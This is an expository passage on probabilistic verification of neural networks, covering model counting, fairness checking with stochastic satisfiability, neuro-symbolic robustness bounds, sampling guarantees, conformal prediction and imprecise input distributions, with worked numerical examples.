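Binarised networks translate directly into clauses, so a propositional model counter can do the counting. Teodora Baluta and colleagues took this approach in 2019 with NPAQ, which uses approximate counting. The neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1, for example, outputs +1 when at least two inputs agree with their weights. Four of the eight input combinations meet this condition, so the probability of a +1 output is 1/2 if all combinations are equally likely. In a larger network, the input must determine the values of the atoms that keep the running counts, or the counter would count some inputs more than once.

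Marzari and colleagues object that binarising a network generally changes which inputs violate the property. We can therefore infer little about the original from a count for the binarised version.

### Fairness and random quantifiers

Demographic parity is a property of a population, so no single input can violate it. A common requirement is that the rate of positive decisions for a disadvantaged group be at least 0.8 times the rate for an advantaged group.

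FairSquare, which Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues published in 2017, checks this with bounds on probabilities. It uses an SMT solver to find boxes of inputs that all receive the same decision, adds up their probabilities under a population model, and refines the boxes until the bounds place the ratio above or below the threshold. Suppose the rate is between 0.30 and 0.34 for the first group and between 0.36 and 0.40 for the second. The ratio is then between 0.75 and 0.94, which is too wide a range to decide whether the requirement holds. If refinement narrows the rates to between 0.31 and 0.32 and between 0.37 and 0.38, the ratio is at least 0.815 and the requirement holds. PV uses the same scheme but replaces the SMT calls with bound propagation, which takes far less time per box.

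Justicia, a 2021 tool by Bishwamittra Ghosh and colleagues, verifies fairness by stochastic satisfiability. This extends Boolean satisfiability with a random quantifier. In an ordinary formula, the solver may choose the value of every atom, which corresponds to the quantifier "there exists". A random quantifier ℛ instead makes an atom true with a given probability. The value of the whole formula is a probability, which we can calculate from the innermost quantifier outwards:

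| Quantifier | Value |
|---|---|
| ∃p (there exists) | The larger of the values for p true and p false |
| ∀p (for all) | The smaller of the two |
| ℛp with probability r | r times the value for p true, plus 1 − r times the value for p false |

With only existential quantifiers, this is ordinary satisfiability. With only random ones, it is weighted model counting.

Suppose an employer accepts applicants who have a degree and applicants in group g who pass a test. Half of all applicants have a degree and 80% would pass the test, independently of each other and of the group. The formula ∃g ℛdegree ℛtest (accepted) has the value 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, the acceptance rate of the favoured group. Replacing ∃g with ∀g gives 0.5, the rate of the other group. The ratio is 0.56, well below 0.8. When several attributes define the groups, the quantifiers find the most and least favoured combinations without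 a separate calculation for each one.

Stochastic SMT allows the formula to contain arithmetic. For a real-valued random variable, the weighted average becomes an integral weighted by the variable's density. The probability that the small network violates the property is then the value of ℛx (f(x) ≥ 0.5), with x uniform on [−1, 1].

### Networks inside a probabilistic system

Some systems pass a network's predictions to a set of logical rules. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, consider a car with two networks. One estimates the probability of a red light and of a car in front, and the other divides its probability between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. For probabilities of 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front and 0.7 for braking, the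 rule holds with probability

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.724.

Manginas and colleagues bound how much a slight change to the camera image can alter this number. They treat the system as robust if the number stays above 0.5. This is a worst-case guarantee about a probability the system outputs, so it involves no distribution over images.

If each network output has a known range, the formula takes its minimum and maximum values at the ends of those ranges. With n outputs there are 2ⁿ combinations of endpoints, and each requires a weighted model count. Finding exact bounds is NP^#P-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP search in which checking each candidate requires solving a counting problem. An alternative is to compile the rules once into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, attach it to the networks, and propagate intervals through the networks and circuit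 together.

The method loses little precision in the rules. On a task that adds five handwritten digits, it proved 76.67% of cases robust, compared with 78.31% when an optimiser handled the circuit exactly. Marabou took 314 seconds per image to verify the digit recogniser alone, several orders of magnitude longer than the new method took for the whole system.

The method took 0.09 seconds per dashcam image. It proved 96.8% of the images robust to changes of 0.00001 per pixel, but only 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. Because interval bounds are loose, many of the images it could not prove robust may still be robust.

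Another approach is to make violations impossible. Kurscheidt and colleagues add a final layer that turns a network's output into a probability distribution restricted to an allowed region, such as the walkable part of a map. The layer sets the density to zero outside the region and uses WMI to rescale the rest. The model then never predicts that a pedestrian will walk through a wall, but its predictions within the region can still be wrong.

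### Guarantees from samples

Sampling requires only the ability to run the network. If n independent inputs are drawn from the distribution, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the observed violation rate is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, about 38,000 runs are enough. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so the method also works for models far too large for any verifier described here.

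The guarantee may fail, but raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only increases the number of runs from about 38,000 to 73,000. Rare violations are a more serious limitation. If n runs produce no violation, the true probability is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. Establishing a bound of one in a million with 99.9% confidence therefore takes 6.9 million runs without a violation, and a bound of one in a billion takes a thousand times as many. A verifier can prove that the probability is zero, which no number of runs can do.

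Conformal prediction uses samples to give a different guarantee. It calculates a score for each calibration example, such as the network's error, and sorts the scores. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any position among the others. With 99 calibration examples, the new score exceeds the 95th smallest with a probability of at most 5%. This requires no knowledge of the distribution. But the 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets and new examples, so the error rate can be higher for an unlucky calibration set or a particular kind of input. The guarantee also no longer applies if conditions change after calibration.

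### The assumed distribution and the adversary

An exactly computed probability is only as accurate as the assumed input distribution. For the small network, changing the input density from uniform to 1 − |x| lowers the violation probability from 1/2 to 1/4. The ACAS Xu rates above assume that all encounters in a region are equally likely, which is probably not true of real air traffic.

One reply is that the assumption is at least explicit, so others can replace it and repeat the calculation. It can also be weaker than a single distribution. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, describe each input by a list of intervals and give each interval a range of possible probabilities. For example, if we know only that |x| < 0.5 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the small network violates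 the property with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4.

When a network has several inputs, their dependence on one another may also be uncertain. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues represent this uncertainty by upper and lower limits on the copula, the function that links the separate distributions to the joint one. They derive rules for carrying both kinds of uncertainty through the layers of a network. The bounds hold for every distribution that fits the description, as in probabilistic satisfiability. The work is theoretical so far, and vague information about many inputs could make the bounds too wide to be useful.

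The objection is correct, however, that a low violation probability offers no protection against someone who searches for violations. Morettin and colleagues propose their robustness measure for random noise, not for a rational attacker, against whom the ordinary query is the right one.

Stochastic SMT can express many situations that involve both chance and an attacker through the order of its quantifiers. Suppose x is uniform on [−1, 1] and an attacker can add any d between −0.1 and 0.1. If the attacker sees x first, the formula is ℛx ∃d (f(x + d) ≥ 0.5). The attack succeeds whenever |x| ≥ 0.4, so the probability of a violation rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the attacker must choose d in advance, the formula is ∃d ℛx (f(x + d) ≥ 0.5), and its value is still 0.5, because any shift adds as many violating inputs on one side as it removes on the other.
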